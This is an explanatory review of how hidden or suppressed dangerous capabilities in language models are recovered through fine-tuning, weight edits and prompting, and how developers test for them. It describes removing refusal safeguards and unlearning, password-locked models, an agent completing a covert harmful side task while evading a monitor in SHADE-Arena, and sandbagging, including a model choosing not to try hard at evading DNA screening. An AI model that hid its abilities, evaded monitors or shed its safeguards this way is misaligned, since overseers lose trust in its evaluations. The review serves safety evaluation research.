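How much the budget matters depends on the shape of the curve. Wei and colleagues gave an open 32-billion-parameter model eight hours of computing on a single high-end chip to improve its own performance as a hacking agent. With no outside help, its score on a set of hacking puzzles for high-school students rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) reports that success on Cybench, a harder set of puzzles, also rose with the money spent per attempt, although unevenly. On a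 test of defensive security work, the runs that spent more did not necessarily win. In *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026), one model gained almost nothing on Cybench from a much larger token budget. For that model on that test, an arbitrary budget would have done little harm. (These studies measured how effort improves performance on a task, which may follow a different curve from the effort of getting past a gate.)

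### When recovery gets cheaper

K also depends on the date, so even a complete curve is accurate only for the day of the test. According to AISI, research indicates that better elicitation can improve a model's performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. *The Elicitation Game*, a study of models with deliberately hidden abilities, notes that people have sometimes brought out latent capabilities long after a model's release. If the time needed to get past the invented gate halved every six months, the team that now needs eleven weeks to reach 60 would need about five days in two years.

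The time needed to recover a capability can also drop suddenly when someone publishes a method. Finding a way past the gate takes the team eleven weeks, but using a published method might take an afternoon. Once the team posts its method online, the ordinary user with one day to spend moves from 9 to 60 or more. The table doesn't show this because its figures assume that each actor works alone. To predict what ordinary users will be able to do next year, an evaluator therefore has to estimate the resources of the most capable person who might publish a method.

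The person who recovers the capability could be almost anyone. In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the framework's first version, Zvi Mowshowitz argues that no small team can bring out everything the internet eventually will, and that companies should set their thresholds accordingly. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* accepts part of this argument. It describes testers as stand-ins for attackers, which means the testers have to be at least as capable as the attackers. A hundred full-time contractors can plausibly stand in for lone terrorists, since they are more numerous, are probably more skilled, and can read the same published research, but no team can stand in for "the entirety of the ML research community".

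Redwood Research proposes forecasting improvements in methods, watching for them, and repeating the tests as they arrive. This works as long as the model stays on secure servers, where the developer can respond to a bad result. The developer of a closed model can also block a published method, and Anthropic's policy required the company to show that it would find and fix such breaches promptly. The ordinary user's score then jumps to 60 when a method is published and drops again when the developer blocks it, so the risk depends largely on how many days pass in between.

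The developer has no such remedy once the weights are public. Anthropic conceded in a footnote to its policy that a model might then be unable to pass its attack tests, because fine-tuning would probably remove the safeguards easily.

### Margins, forecasts and expiry dates

Supporters of the third view can account for some of this uncertainty by adding a safety margin, so that the developer acts before the measured score reaches the threshold. If modest fine-tuning adds six points, as in the table, a developer that tests without fine-tuning should treat 54 as the limit instead of 60. The European Commission's chapter requires a margin that allows for incomplete elicitation, later gains in capability, and safeguards that people circumvent or switch off.

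The right margin is hard to know in advance. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models tend to score higher with large budgets, so tests with a small fixed budget may understate each generation by more than the last. A margin that was ample for an older model could therefore be too small for a newer one.

Forecasts have a similar weakness. Anthropic committed to informally estimating how much its test results would rise with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. It also allowed for the possibility that someone would steal the model, or modify it through the company's own fine-tuning products, in the months after testing. But it said that estimating these effects was "very difficult given the state of research today". Its policy called for a new comprehensive assessment once six months' worth of better methods had accumulated, and it used calendar months because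 it couldn't measure the improvements themselves.

An expiry date is more modest, because it doesn't require predicting how fast attackers will improve. The EU chapter requires developers to list the foreseeable conditions that would invalidate their reasons for calling a risk acceptable. They must also update their report on their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, and sooner if something material changes, such as the computing power available to the model when it runs. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* includes a similar commitment to document when a justification may stop holding.

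An expired finding is only useful to a developer that can still act on it, by tightening the gate or withdrawing the service. A company that publishes its weights can do neither, so its finding has to hold for any budget and method that anyone later applies to the model. In that case the third view leads to the same answer as the weights view. The same is true of a closed model if the developer can't rule out theft by someone able to run it. The third view therefore supports a verdict of "below the threshold" only when the developer can show that the relevant attackers won't get the weights and that getting past the gate would take more resources than they have.

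### An ability behind a secret key

In the table, the capability is in the weights and everyone who holds the weights can recover it. To separate these two conditions, suppose a developer trains a model to answer hazardous biology questions competently only when the prompt contains a secret 256-bit key. Suppose also that no amount of fine-tuning or inspection of the weights offers a shortcut. The model scores 72 with the key and 9 without it.

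There are 2^256 possible keys, or about 10^77. A thief who copied the weights and tried a trillion keys per second would need, on average, more than 10^57 years to find the right one. K is therefore 9 for the thief on any budget they could have, and 72 for the keyholder after a minute.

This capability is present on the weights view. It is also present under the definition from Greenblatt and colleagues, because a 32-byte key is far too short to contain a course in virology, so the knowledge must come from the weights. On the third view, the capability is present for the keyholder and absent for the thief. The third view is better for estimating what the thief could do, since without the key the stolen copy is no more dangerous than a model that never learned the subject. The weights view is better for an inventory of what the developer has built, and it also accounts for the risk that someone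 leaks the key. A single message containing the key would move every holder of the weights from 9 to 72, just as a published jailbreak would do for users of the API.

Developers already use something like this lock when they store a model. The EU chapter calls for encryption of at least 256 bits, with the keys on a dedicated security chip. A thief who takes only the encrypted file can't run the model, but nobody would say the model loses its knowledge of virology whenever the developer encrypts the file. This protection also ends when the model runs, because the developer has to decrypt the weights to use them, whereas the imagined lock would have to hold while the rest of the model was running on the thief's computer.

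A perfect lock would also hide the capability from an auditor who did not know about the lock. The auditor could switch off every gate they knew of, fine-tune the model and still record a 9. That score would be a fair estimate of what the thief could get from the model, but far too low for the keyholder. Greenblatt and colleagues compare deliberate hiding of this kind to Volkswagen's concealment of its cars' emissions.

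Something other than a person can also unlock a capability. Redwood Research distinguishes between what a human adversary could extract from a model and what the model might do by itself when something it encounters in real use unlocks the behaviour. K(a, r) covers only the human adversary. If a model used an ability only when it detected that it was not being tested, every human actor in the table might score 9 even though the model could still use the ability itself.

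The locks researchers have trained into language models are much weaker than the imagined one. Greenblatt and colleagues trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password, but a few good demonstrations were often enough to restore the hidden ability without the password.

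## How easily suppressed capabilities are recovered

Password locks are laboratory devices. Developers who want to keep a dangerous ability from users rely on gates, refusal training, unlearning or data filtering, and researchers have measured what it takes to recover an ability after each of these. Their results give measured values for C, the smallest budget with which someone with the weights can reach a threshold.

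For a gate, C is zero apart from the compute needed to run the model, since anyone who holds the weights can leave the gate out. Undoing the other suppression methods takes from one training step to training on hundreds of millions of tokens.

### Refusal training

FAR.AI, the organisation that wants companies to publish both gates-off and gates-on scores, has also measured how much danger refusal training hides. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested five of Meta's Llama 3 models, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and five of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models, with 0.5 to 72 billion. For each model they multiplied two measurements:

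effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance

Accuracy is the share of correct answers on the full WMDP, a set of nearly 4,000 mild multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The researchers counted the option the model gave the highest probability as its answer, so even a model about to refuse received a score. Compliance is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers, out of 1,111 that the researchers generated. The safety gap is the difference in the product of accuracy and compliance before and after someone removes the model's safeguards.

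The researchers removed the safeguards by fine-tuning on 51 harmful requests with compliant answers, or by editing the weights directly without training. On the biology questions, the original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, while the versions without safeguards complied with up to 95%. Accuracy stayed at around 55% for the smallest model and 85% for the largest.

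*The Safety Gap Toolkit* reports that the gap widens with scale in both families. Larger models know more, so this follows almost directly from the arithmetic. If compliance rises from 5% to 95% at every size, the gap is 0.9 times the accuracy, or about 0.50 for the smallest Llama and 0.77 for the largest. Refusal training hides this difference in knowledge. With the safeguards in place, most of the Llama models scored below 0.05 whatever their size, so a test under those conditions would have rated a 1-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter model as about equally harmless.

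The product is a rough measure because it assumes that a model would answer dangerous questions as accurately as mild ones, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge may overstate the danger. Fine-tuning also lowered scores on harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. The direct edit caused almost no such loss.

These models had ordinary refusal training. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested whether newer models or special defences would resist tampering better. They used 21 open models of up to 8 billion parameters, five of them with defences that other researchers had added, and tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, with 40 settings for each kind. An automated grader scored the answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1 for compliance, detail and plausibility. Every model scored at least 0.74 under the attack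 that worked best against it. In smaller trials on larger models, 64 harmful examples were enough to raise the score of a 70-billion-parameter Llama to 0.93 and that of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen to 0.86.

Hossain and colleagues counted an attack only if the model kept at least 90% of its score on a test of general knowledge. When they dropped this condition, one Qwen model became highly compliant, but its general score fell from 59% to 18%. Such a model answers dangerous requests, but probably incorrectly, so compliance alone is poor evidence that an attack has recovered a capability.

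*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, repeats a description of safety fine-tuning as a "wrapper" around abilities that remain underneath. The figures from both studies fit this description well, because a few dozen examples cannot teach a model virology, and the knowledge scores did not rise when the refusals disappeared.

### Unlearning

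Early tests suggested that unlearning is easy to reverse, even though it targets the knowledge itself and so ought to be harder to undo. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rewording the questions, or adding five worked examples to the prompt, could raise an unlearned model's accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated text restored nearly all of its former performance. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024) is another early study in which a small amount of fine-tuning brought back what unlearning had suppressed.

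Some suppressed capabilities can be recovered without training. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which changing an unlearned model's activations, but not its weights, brought its score on WMDP-Bio, the biology part of WMDP, to 64.7%. The model had scored 64.4% before unlearning. The intervention closely resembled a steering gate, but it undid the suppression instead of imposing it.

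Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) made the broadest comparison in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They applied eight unlearning methods to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and kept eight snapshots from each training run, then added one public model for a total of 65. Several methods scramble the model's activations on hazardous text while preserving them on ordinary text. Gradient Difference trains the model to predict hazardous text badly, and TAR trains it against simulated tampering.

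Each model then faced eleven attacks from two families:

- Five input attacks changed only the prompt. Four were automated searches and one was a prompt written by a person.
- Six tampering attacks changed the model. Two disturbed its activations, one deleted some of its weights, and three fine-tuned it, in one case on nothing but harmless encyclopedia text.

The original model scored 70% on WMDP-Bio, where guessing gives 25%. The table shows the best snapshot for each method. The last column divides the points regained through tampering by the points lost through unlearning.

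| Unlearning method | After unlearning | After the best input attack | After the best tampering attack | Share of the loss regained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient Difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 93% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 70% |
| RMU with adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 84% |
| RepNoise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 88% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% | all of it |
| Representation Rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 91% |
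| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 19% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 85% |

The fine-tuning used at most 16 steps and 128 examples. A single step on 64 examples raised the score by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. An evaluator who had tried only prompts would have concluded that most of these models had almost no knowledge of the subject.

TAR resisted recovery best, but the TAR model scored only 0.12 out of 1 on a test of conversation, against 0.78 for the original, and its writing was often not fluent. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) describes the same trade-off across six unlearning set-ups, where either the knowledge tends to be recoverable or the method destroys too much else.

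O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio, so some of the rise after fine-tuning could come from better test-taking. TAR's 36% is therefore not evidence of recovered biology knowledge. The other seven methods ended between 57% and 71%, which is more than this strategy can explain.

### Using tampering to predict other attacks

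Che and colleagues also tested whether evaluators could use tampering to gauge the risk from prompts that nobody has invented yet. This matters for closed models, whose users can change the prompt but not the weights. For this test, they treated the input attacks as stand-ins for future jailbreaks and compared them with the two fine-tuning attacks that used biology papers. The better fine-tuning attack did at least as well as the best input attack on 64 of the 65 models.

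As a stricter test, AISI supplied a private attack that most of the research team could not see. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models. Gentler kinds of tampering were less powerful but tended to succeed on the same models as the input attacks. The researchers also used the results of four attacks to predict a model's worst case under input attacks. Including tampering among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83.

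The researchers repeated the experiment with refusal training and got similar results. They used nine existing versions of the same Llama model, eight that other developers had trained to refuse harmful requests and one helpful-only. Tampering worked on all eight safety-trained versions, and fine-tuning again tended to do better than prompts. Nine models were too few to establish a reliable correlation between tampering and input attacks.

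The 64 out of 65 result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because all the models descend from one Llama model and eight snapshots of one training run are bound to behave alike. The evidence is closer to eight or nine independent results. AISI's attack also beat fine-tuning on five models. A developer can reasonably use a fine-tuning test as a cautious estimate of what jailbreaks might extract from its app, but not as an upper limit. OpenAI has run fine-tuning of this general kind on its open model gpt-oss.

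### Telling recovery from new teaching

Fine-tuning on biology papers might teach a model biology rather than recover suppressed knowledge. A higher score afterwards would then show only that the model learns quickly, and unlearning might have erased the knowledge after all. The number of training steps alone is not enough to tell which happened, because nobody knows in advance how many steps a model without the knowledge would need.

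Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, start from a definition of removal:

I(U(θ), Y) = 0

Here θ is the model's weights, U(θ) is the weights after unlearning, and Y is the correct answer to some question. I is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing helps to predict another. Suppose the question is whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. If the true answer had been 1949 instead of 1948, and the training data had said so, the weights of a model that had fully unlearned the fact should not differ in any predictable way. A gate completely fails to meet this definition because it leaves θ unchanged.

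Nobody can compute I for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an experiment:

1. They choose facts that the model knows and that do not help anyone guess one another, such as the years of events in the twentieth century.
2. They apply unlearning to all of them.
3. They divide the facts into five groups of 157 and retrain the model on four groups, or 628 facts.
4. They test it on the fifth group, which the retraining never touched.

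The retraining cannot have taught the model the facts in the fifth group. If it gets them right, they were still in the weights, and practice on the other groups has made them accessible again. The result is a ratio:

recovery rate = unlearned model's accuracy after retraining / original model's accuracy after the same retraining

Deeb and Roger tested three unlearning methods, mainly on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. Their test data covered historical dates, general knowledge and a version of WMDP from which they had removed overlapping questions. The recovery rate was at least 88% in every case where unlearning had left the model's other abilities almost intact. Guessing inflates this rate a little. If the original model scored 80%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 70%. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the unlearned model would have regained about 83%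 of the original's knowledge.

#### What the control adds

The argument depends on the facts being independent. Training on 628 practice questions might teach a model how the test works, or which decades the correct answers tend to fall in. To check, Deeb and Roger invented names and gave them random years of birth. They trained a model that had never seen these birthdays on four groups of them and tested it on the fifth. Its highest score, across several attempts with different settings, was 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Training on some birthdays therefore taught the model almost nothing about the others, so a much higher score from an unlearned model must come from information already in its weights.

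This control covers only the birthdays. Real facts have patterns that make some answers easy to rule out, such as a moon landing in 1920, and Deeb and Roger had no version of Llama trained without information about the twentieth century. For hazardous biology, the natural control would be a model whose developers had filtered the subject out of its training data.

The one encouraging result for unlearning also came from the birthdays. Deeb and Roger first taught them to the model by fine-tuning, then applied the three methods. RMU again left most of the information recoverable, but the recovery rate for the other two methods was below 35%. Guessing alone would give a rate of about 25% if the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, so there was little left to recover. This is probably because facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning are only shallowly embedded and so are easy to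 remove. Dangerous knowledge usually comes from pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a vast collection of text, so a developer that tests an unlearning method on freshly taught facts will probably overrate it.

High recovery is strong evidence that the knowledge was there, but low recovery is weaker evidence that it was absent. If a method hid each fact in a different part of the network, training on some facts might not bring back the rest. The test also needs separate facts, and many dangerous abilities are skills. Deeb and Roger give coding as an example of an ability that is hard to split into independent pieces. Growing a pathogen takes both facts and skills, so their test could cover only part of it.

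### Data left out of training

O'Brien and colleagues, from AISI and the research group EleutherAI, built models that come close to the missing control. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each, and for some of them they filtered out text about hazardous biology. Their strong filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version sent flagged documents from the final phase to a classifier for a second check. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power for training, and the filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on subjects outside biology.

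The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on 305 million tokens of hazardous-biology papers, in about 10,000 steps. The models still showed substantial resistance. They withstood more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models that had received the best available suppression after training. This also answers much of the sceptic's objection to Che and colleagues' results. If thousands of steps on such papers are not enough to teach the subject to a model that never learned it, 16 steps are very unlikely to have taught it to the unlearned Llamas. (The models and test versions differ, so the comparison is only approximate.)

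Harmless fine-tuning distinguishes suppression from absence even more clearly. When O'Brien and colleagues trained their models on ordinary encyclopedia text, the suppressed models quickly regained their hazardous knowledge. The filtered models did not improve, because they had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

A missing capability is hard to add mainly because the attacker needs the right training text. The 10,000 training steps took only about 17 hours on two high-end chips, which a small group could rent. *Understanding AI from the Inside* cites the work as a reason for developers to prevent dangerous abilities from forming.

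Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, compared recovery costs within one experiment. They trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and tried to rid it of biology in several ways. Then they counted how much biology text it took to make each version as good at predicting such text as a model with normal training:

- After RMU unlearning, it took 13 million tokens.
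- After a filter that removed only biology articles, it took 85 million.
- After a filter that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, it took 92 million.

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. Catching up after the strict filter took about two-thirds of that amount, which is close to teaching the subject from the beginning. The unlearned model needed less than a tenth of the original 137 million, so most of its knowledge of biology must have survived.

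Shilov and colleagues also tested their own method, which matched the strict filter at 92 million tokens. During training, it directs what the network learns about the unwanted subject into a small, designated part, which the developer then sets to zero. One training run therefore yields two models. The version before deletion has the capability in its weights, and a developer could keep it for trusted biologists. Recovering the capability after deletion takes about as many tokens as it does in a model that was never trained on the data.

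The size of filtering's advantage is less certain. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters on data with medical text removed, as a harmless substitute for weapons knowledge. At the largest size, undoing a filter that deleted individual medical words and phrases took 13 times as many tokens as undoing RMU, while undoing a filter that dropped whole documents took only 1.5 times as many. Shilov and colleagues' figures give a ratio of between six and seven for filtering whole articles. The subjects, filters and model sizes all differed, so "more than ten times" should not serve as a general rule.

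Rathi and Radford's results on scale are more consistent. Larger models needed less fine-tuning to catch up, relative to the computing power spent on training them, whichever method the researchers had used. The drop was steeper for unlearning, so the advantage of filtering grew with size. Filtering also suppressed the capability more in larger models before any fine-tuning. Their largest word-filtered model was only as good at medical text as an unfiltered model trained with a seven-thousandth of the computing power. However, these models are small by current standards, and predicting medical text is quite different from carrying out a dangerous task.

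| State of the capability | What someone with the weights had to spend | What came back |
|---|---|---|
| Behind a gate | Nothing | All of it |
| Under refusal training | 51 examples, or a weight edit without training | Compliance rose from under 5% to as much as 95%; the knowledge had never gone |
| After unlearning | At most 128 examples and 16 steps | At least 70% of the lost score for seven of eight methods |
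| After filtering, 254 million parameters | 85–92 million tokens | Parity with an unfiltered model |
| After filtering, 6.9 billion parameters | 305 million tokens and 10,000 steps | The models still resisted |

#### Dangerous information in the prompt

Even without further training, a filtered model can use hazardous information supplied in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract in the prompt. Their filtered models had never learned the hazardous facts, but they performed well when the prompt included the abstract.

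Under Greenblatt and colleagues' definition, a capability that depends on having the answer in the prompt does not count as present. Such a capability still affects the risk, since many AI products can search the web. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone with a search tool could read the same papers without the model's help, which limits what the model adds. That is a good reply for a single fact in an abstract, but a weaker one for a model that can gather findings from fifty papers and turn them into a plan, which their questions did not test.

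Circuit breaking (called Representation Rerouting in Che and colleagues' comparison), which suppresses capabilities after training, made the filtered models bad at using hazardous passages. Combining it with filtering protected against more kinds of attack than either method alone. But no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning together with putting the passage in the prompt.

### Attempts at removal that lasts

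Lasting unlearning would be valuable because few developers can afford to retrain a large model each time they find another subject to remove. Several groups reported progress in 2026. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) supplements existing methods with a component that acts on the less prominent parts of a model's internal representations. After an attempt to restore the removed knowledge by further training, the models were less accurate on hazardous biology, computer security and historical dates than models treated with the existing methods alone, and their general knowledge was preserved.

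*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) presents a method meant to make a model's weights hard to retrain. When a model had been treated with an ordinary unlearning method, three passes through the retraining data raised its accuracy on hazardous biology from 26% to 51%. The new method prevented that recovery in the same test.

*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) offers a way to predict how well a suppressed capability will resist recovery without running an attack. The better predictor is a change concentrated on the weights that matter for the unwanted subject. A large overall change to the weights is a poor predictor, because it may have affected weights that the model needs for everything else. The paper also does not count a model as "meaningfully robust" if its general abilities have collapsed, which would rule out TAR's result in the comparison by Che and colleagues.

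These methods have done well against the attacks their inventors chose, as earlier defences did. Hossain and colleagues cite a review which found that inventors often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but that the best defence survives only several hundred when another team attacks it. Their own benchmark shows how this happens. They tuned a defence called Booster against a weak attack of at most 64 steps, in which only 2% of the training examples were harmful. On one Qwen model, the harmfulness score after the attack fell from 0.56 to 0.07. Against a full-strength attack, every version of the two defences they tuned this way scored 0.82 or higher.

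The 2026 work has not yet changed the conclusion about refusal training. For unlearning, it has produced candidate defences that other teams still need to attack. TamperBench did not cover data filtering, which remains the hardest of these methods to reverse. Once someone has the weights, even a defence that survives several hundred fine-tuning steps delays them only briefly. At the speed of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, 300 steps on a 6.9-billion-parameter model would take about half an hour.

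## How evaluators test for what a gate hides

A developer holds the weights of its own model, so in a gates-off evaluation it can do to the model whatever a thief might do later. The evaluators choose a version of the model, remove its filters and refusals, and supply tools and skilled prompting. They also train the model further if the attackers they have in mind could do so. Then they search the transcripts for signs that the model held back, and report the best result with its uncertainty. Most mistakes in this process make the model look weaker than it is.

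### Choosing the version

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots, during training. Testing an early snapshot lets evaluators start sooner, but the final one may be more capable. Anthropic tested several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6. The 1,000 test transcripts it searched for signs of underperformance came from two partly trained snapshots, as well as the final snapshot and a helpful-only one.

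The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, compared what eight companies had disclosed about their tests of 2025 models. It recorded that Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai ran their final tests for biological and chemical risks on the version they released. It recorded no such detail for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro or Meta's Llama 4, and found no mention of these tests for DeepSeek or Alibaba.

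Testing the released version is a good way to find out what customers will get, but it is less helpful for finding hidden abilities, because that version has learned to refuse. Anthropic's recent models show how a developer can divide the testing between versions. The company releases its strongest models in pairs. Claude Fable is available to everyone and has strong gates on biology and cybersecurity, while vetted users can apply for Claude Mythos, which relaxes them. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the November pair as "the same underlying model". For the June pair, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists which version each test used.

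| Test | Version |
|---|---|
| Help with known biological and chemical weapons: automated tests, expert attacks, trials with teams | Earlier helpful-only snapshot |
| Help with novel biological weapons: automated tests | Final Mythos 5 |
| Cybersecurity ability, tested by Anthropic | Final Mythos 5, safeguards off |
| Cybersecurity ability, tested by AISI | Early checkpoints |
| Answers to openly harmful requests | Both Mythos 5 and Fable 5 |
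| Resistance of the cybersecurity gates to attack | Fable 5, or an older model with very similar gates |

The card for the September pair is harder to follow. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) on Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 begins its results on catastrophic risks by stating that all the evaluations used the final snapshot. Two pages later, it says that several of the scores come from an earlier helpful-only snapshot. The second statement is more specific and probably correct, but readers cannot tell which snapshot produced each score.

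### Removing the gates, then the refusals

In cybersecurity, the gates made a large difference. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 crashes from an old version of the Firefox browser and asked it to turn them into working attacks inside a test environment. With its safeguards off, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of 250 trials. Fable 5 has the same weights, but when its gate flags a request, most Anthropic products pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of trials. On a similar test called ExploitBench, Fable's gate flagged 407 of 410 attempts. Anthropic therefore published no separate cybersecurity scores for Fable and treated it as about equal to Opus 4.8.

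OpenAI also tests without some of its gates. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI tests the model on harmful requests and jailbreaks without the safeguards that surround it in production. The reported cybersecurity results reflect a special access level called Daybreak Blue, and customers with the default configuration may see weaker performance.

Turning off the gates leaves the refusal training in place. Mythos 5 gave harmless responses to 97.09% of a large set of harmful requests with no gates running, and Fable 5 did so for 96.94% with its gates on. A grader who marked refusals as wrong answers would conclude from either version that the model knew almost nothing. The Frontier Model Forum includes distinguishing "capability limitations from safety refusals" among the practices that make comparisons between models accurate.

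Testing a helpful-only version solves most of this problem and lets a developer report ability and refusal side by side. In Anthropic's test of running covert influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 fell well short of the ability needed to run one by itself, while the fully trained model refused. On a similar test, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a higher risk tier. Anthropic called that result inconclusive because the test no longer separates strong models well and uses simulated people as targets.

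"Helpful-only" models can still have some tendency to refuse. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 describes the version that took the influence test as having "reduced safety training". The helpful-only version of Mythos 5 also sometimes considered refusing, which is one reason for evaluators to read the transcripts.

### Tools, prompting and further training

A model without gates or refusals may still do badly because nobody has prompted it well. In the expert tests of Mythos 5, participants could use web search, research tools and a mode that gives the model more time to reason. For one exercise, Anthropic paired each of six biologists with a specialist in getting good work out of language models. In the chemistry tests, Anthropic found that the model gave more help to people who had more expertise and put more effort into elicitation.

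A much simpler technique is to tell the model to keep trying whenever it gives up early. On ExploitBench, the testers ran Mythos 5 a second time with a program that did this, and the average number of milestones it reached rose from 10.44 to 10.75 out of 16. The second run took almost no extra effort, and an evaluator could not have known beforehand that the gain would be small.

Even where the expected attacker could fine-tune the model, fine-tuning does not always work best. In SHADE-Arena, an AI agent has to complete an ordinary task and a harmful side task without arousing the suspicion of a second model that monitors it. Mythos 5 almost never succeeded when the monitor could read its reasoning. Anthropic then tried two kinds of elicitation:

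- An automated search for a better prompt raised the success rate to 9.2%.
- Fine-tuning on successful examples from another test helped less, and it made the model decline the side task more often.

When the monitor could not see the reasoning, the model succeeded 14.4% of the time. Anthropic concluded that the near-zero starting figure had underestimated the model. An evaluator who had tried only fine-tuning would also have underestimated it.

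### Why failure gives only a lower bound

The SHADE-Arena result shows why Bowen and colleagues treat a gates-off score as a lower bound. If evaluators try methods e₁ to eₙ, they measure

best score found = max(score with e₁, …, score with eₙ)

and this can never exceed the best score over all methods, including the ones nobody tried. A success shows that the model can do the task. A failure shows that it did not do the task with those prompts, tools and budgets. AISI made this limit explicit when it tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5 on simulated computer networks, noting that a larger token allowance would probably have improved the results.

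In its August update on GPT-5.6, OpenAI uses the opposite term, saying that it tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort "to get an upper bound". That is reasonable for the settings customers can choose, since a model usually does worse with less reasoning, but a better prompt or a round of fine-tuning could still raise the score. Someone who takes the score as the model's limit could treat a result just below a threshold as safe when it is only the highest so far.

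Evaluators can't easily tell how far a measured score falls below a real model's true score, because nobody knows the true score. Researchers can get around this by building models whose hidden ability they already know.

### Experiments with password-locked models

Greenblatt and colleagues trained password-locked models, which imitate a much weaker model unless they are given the password. In one case, a mathematics model with 7 billion parameters imitated one with 1 billion. The score with the password shows what the model can do, so the researchers could try to restore the ability without the password and measure how much of it each method failed to recover.

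Training a model on the few good demonstrations that often restored a hidden skill could also unlock other skills, even ones that the researchers had locked with a different password. Evaluators of dangerous abilities may therefore be able to unlock what a model hides on harmful tasks by training it on harmless ones.

Demonstrations require somebody who can do the task. When the researchers had no demonstrations and could only grade the model's attempts, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for answers that score well. This often worked too, but it has nothing to reward if the model never produces a good answer. The researchers concluded that fine-tuning is effective for current models but may be unreliable without good demonstrations. Good demonstrations could be lacking when a model is more capable than the people testing it, which is also when an underestimate would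 matter most.

*The Elicitation Game* tested a tougher lock, based on circuit breaking. On multiple-choice questions, prompting alone brought out the hidden ability, while steering the activations did not. On coding tasks, only fine-tuning worked, so a team limited to prompts would have badly underestimated the model's coding ability despite getting the multiple-choice result right.

In both sets of experiments, the researchers added the locks by fine-tuning a finished model, and habits learned in a short round of fine-tuning tend to be shallow. A model that had learned to hide an ability throughout its training might be harder to unlock. The results support fine-tuning as the best available method for revealing hidden abilities, but they do not guarantee that a model that stays weak after fine-tuning has none.

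### Checking for deliberate underperformance

A model is sandbagging when it does badly on a test on purpose. *Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (Ferrara, 2026) describes earlier work in which researchers got GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to underperform selectively on dangerous-capability tests while keeping their general competence. Developers now search their own test records for this behaviour.

For Mythos 5, Anthropic sampled 2,440 transcripts, of which 1,700 came from the helpful-only version's tests on known biological weapons. Another Claude model scored each one for refusals, deliberate errors and half-hearted work. Researchers then read the nine with scores above a set level:

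- In two, the helpful-only model was supposed to design DNA that would evade safety screening, and it reasoned that it should not try too hard at the evasion.
- In six, it considered refusing and then did the task.
- In the last, the model declined to use a trick that would have inflated its score.

Eight doubtful cases in 1,700 is about 0.5%. Anthropic judged that the effect on its conclusions was small, partly because the model generally did the work anyway and pointed out the weaknesses of its answers. It also placed more weight on tests with no obvious connection to harm, which give the model no reason to hold back. That judgment seems fair for the cases the search found. But the search relied on what the model wrote down, so it would have missed cases that left no written trace. After a similar review of Opus 4.6, Anthropic conceded that subtle sandbagging could easily go undetected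 if the model never put its intention into words.

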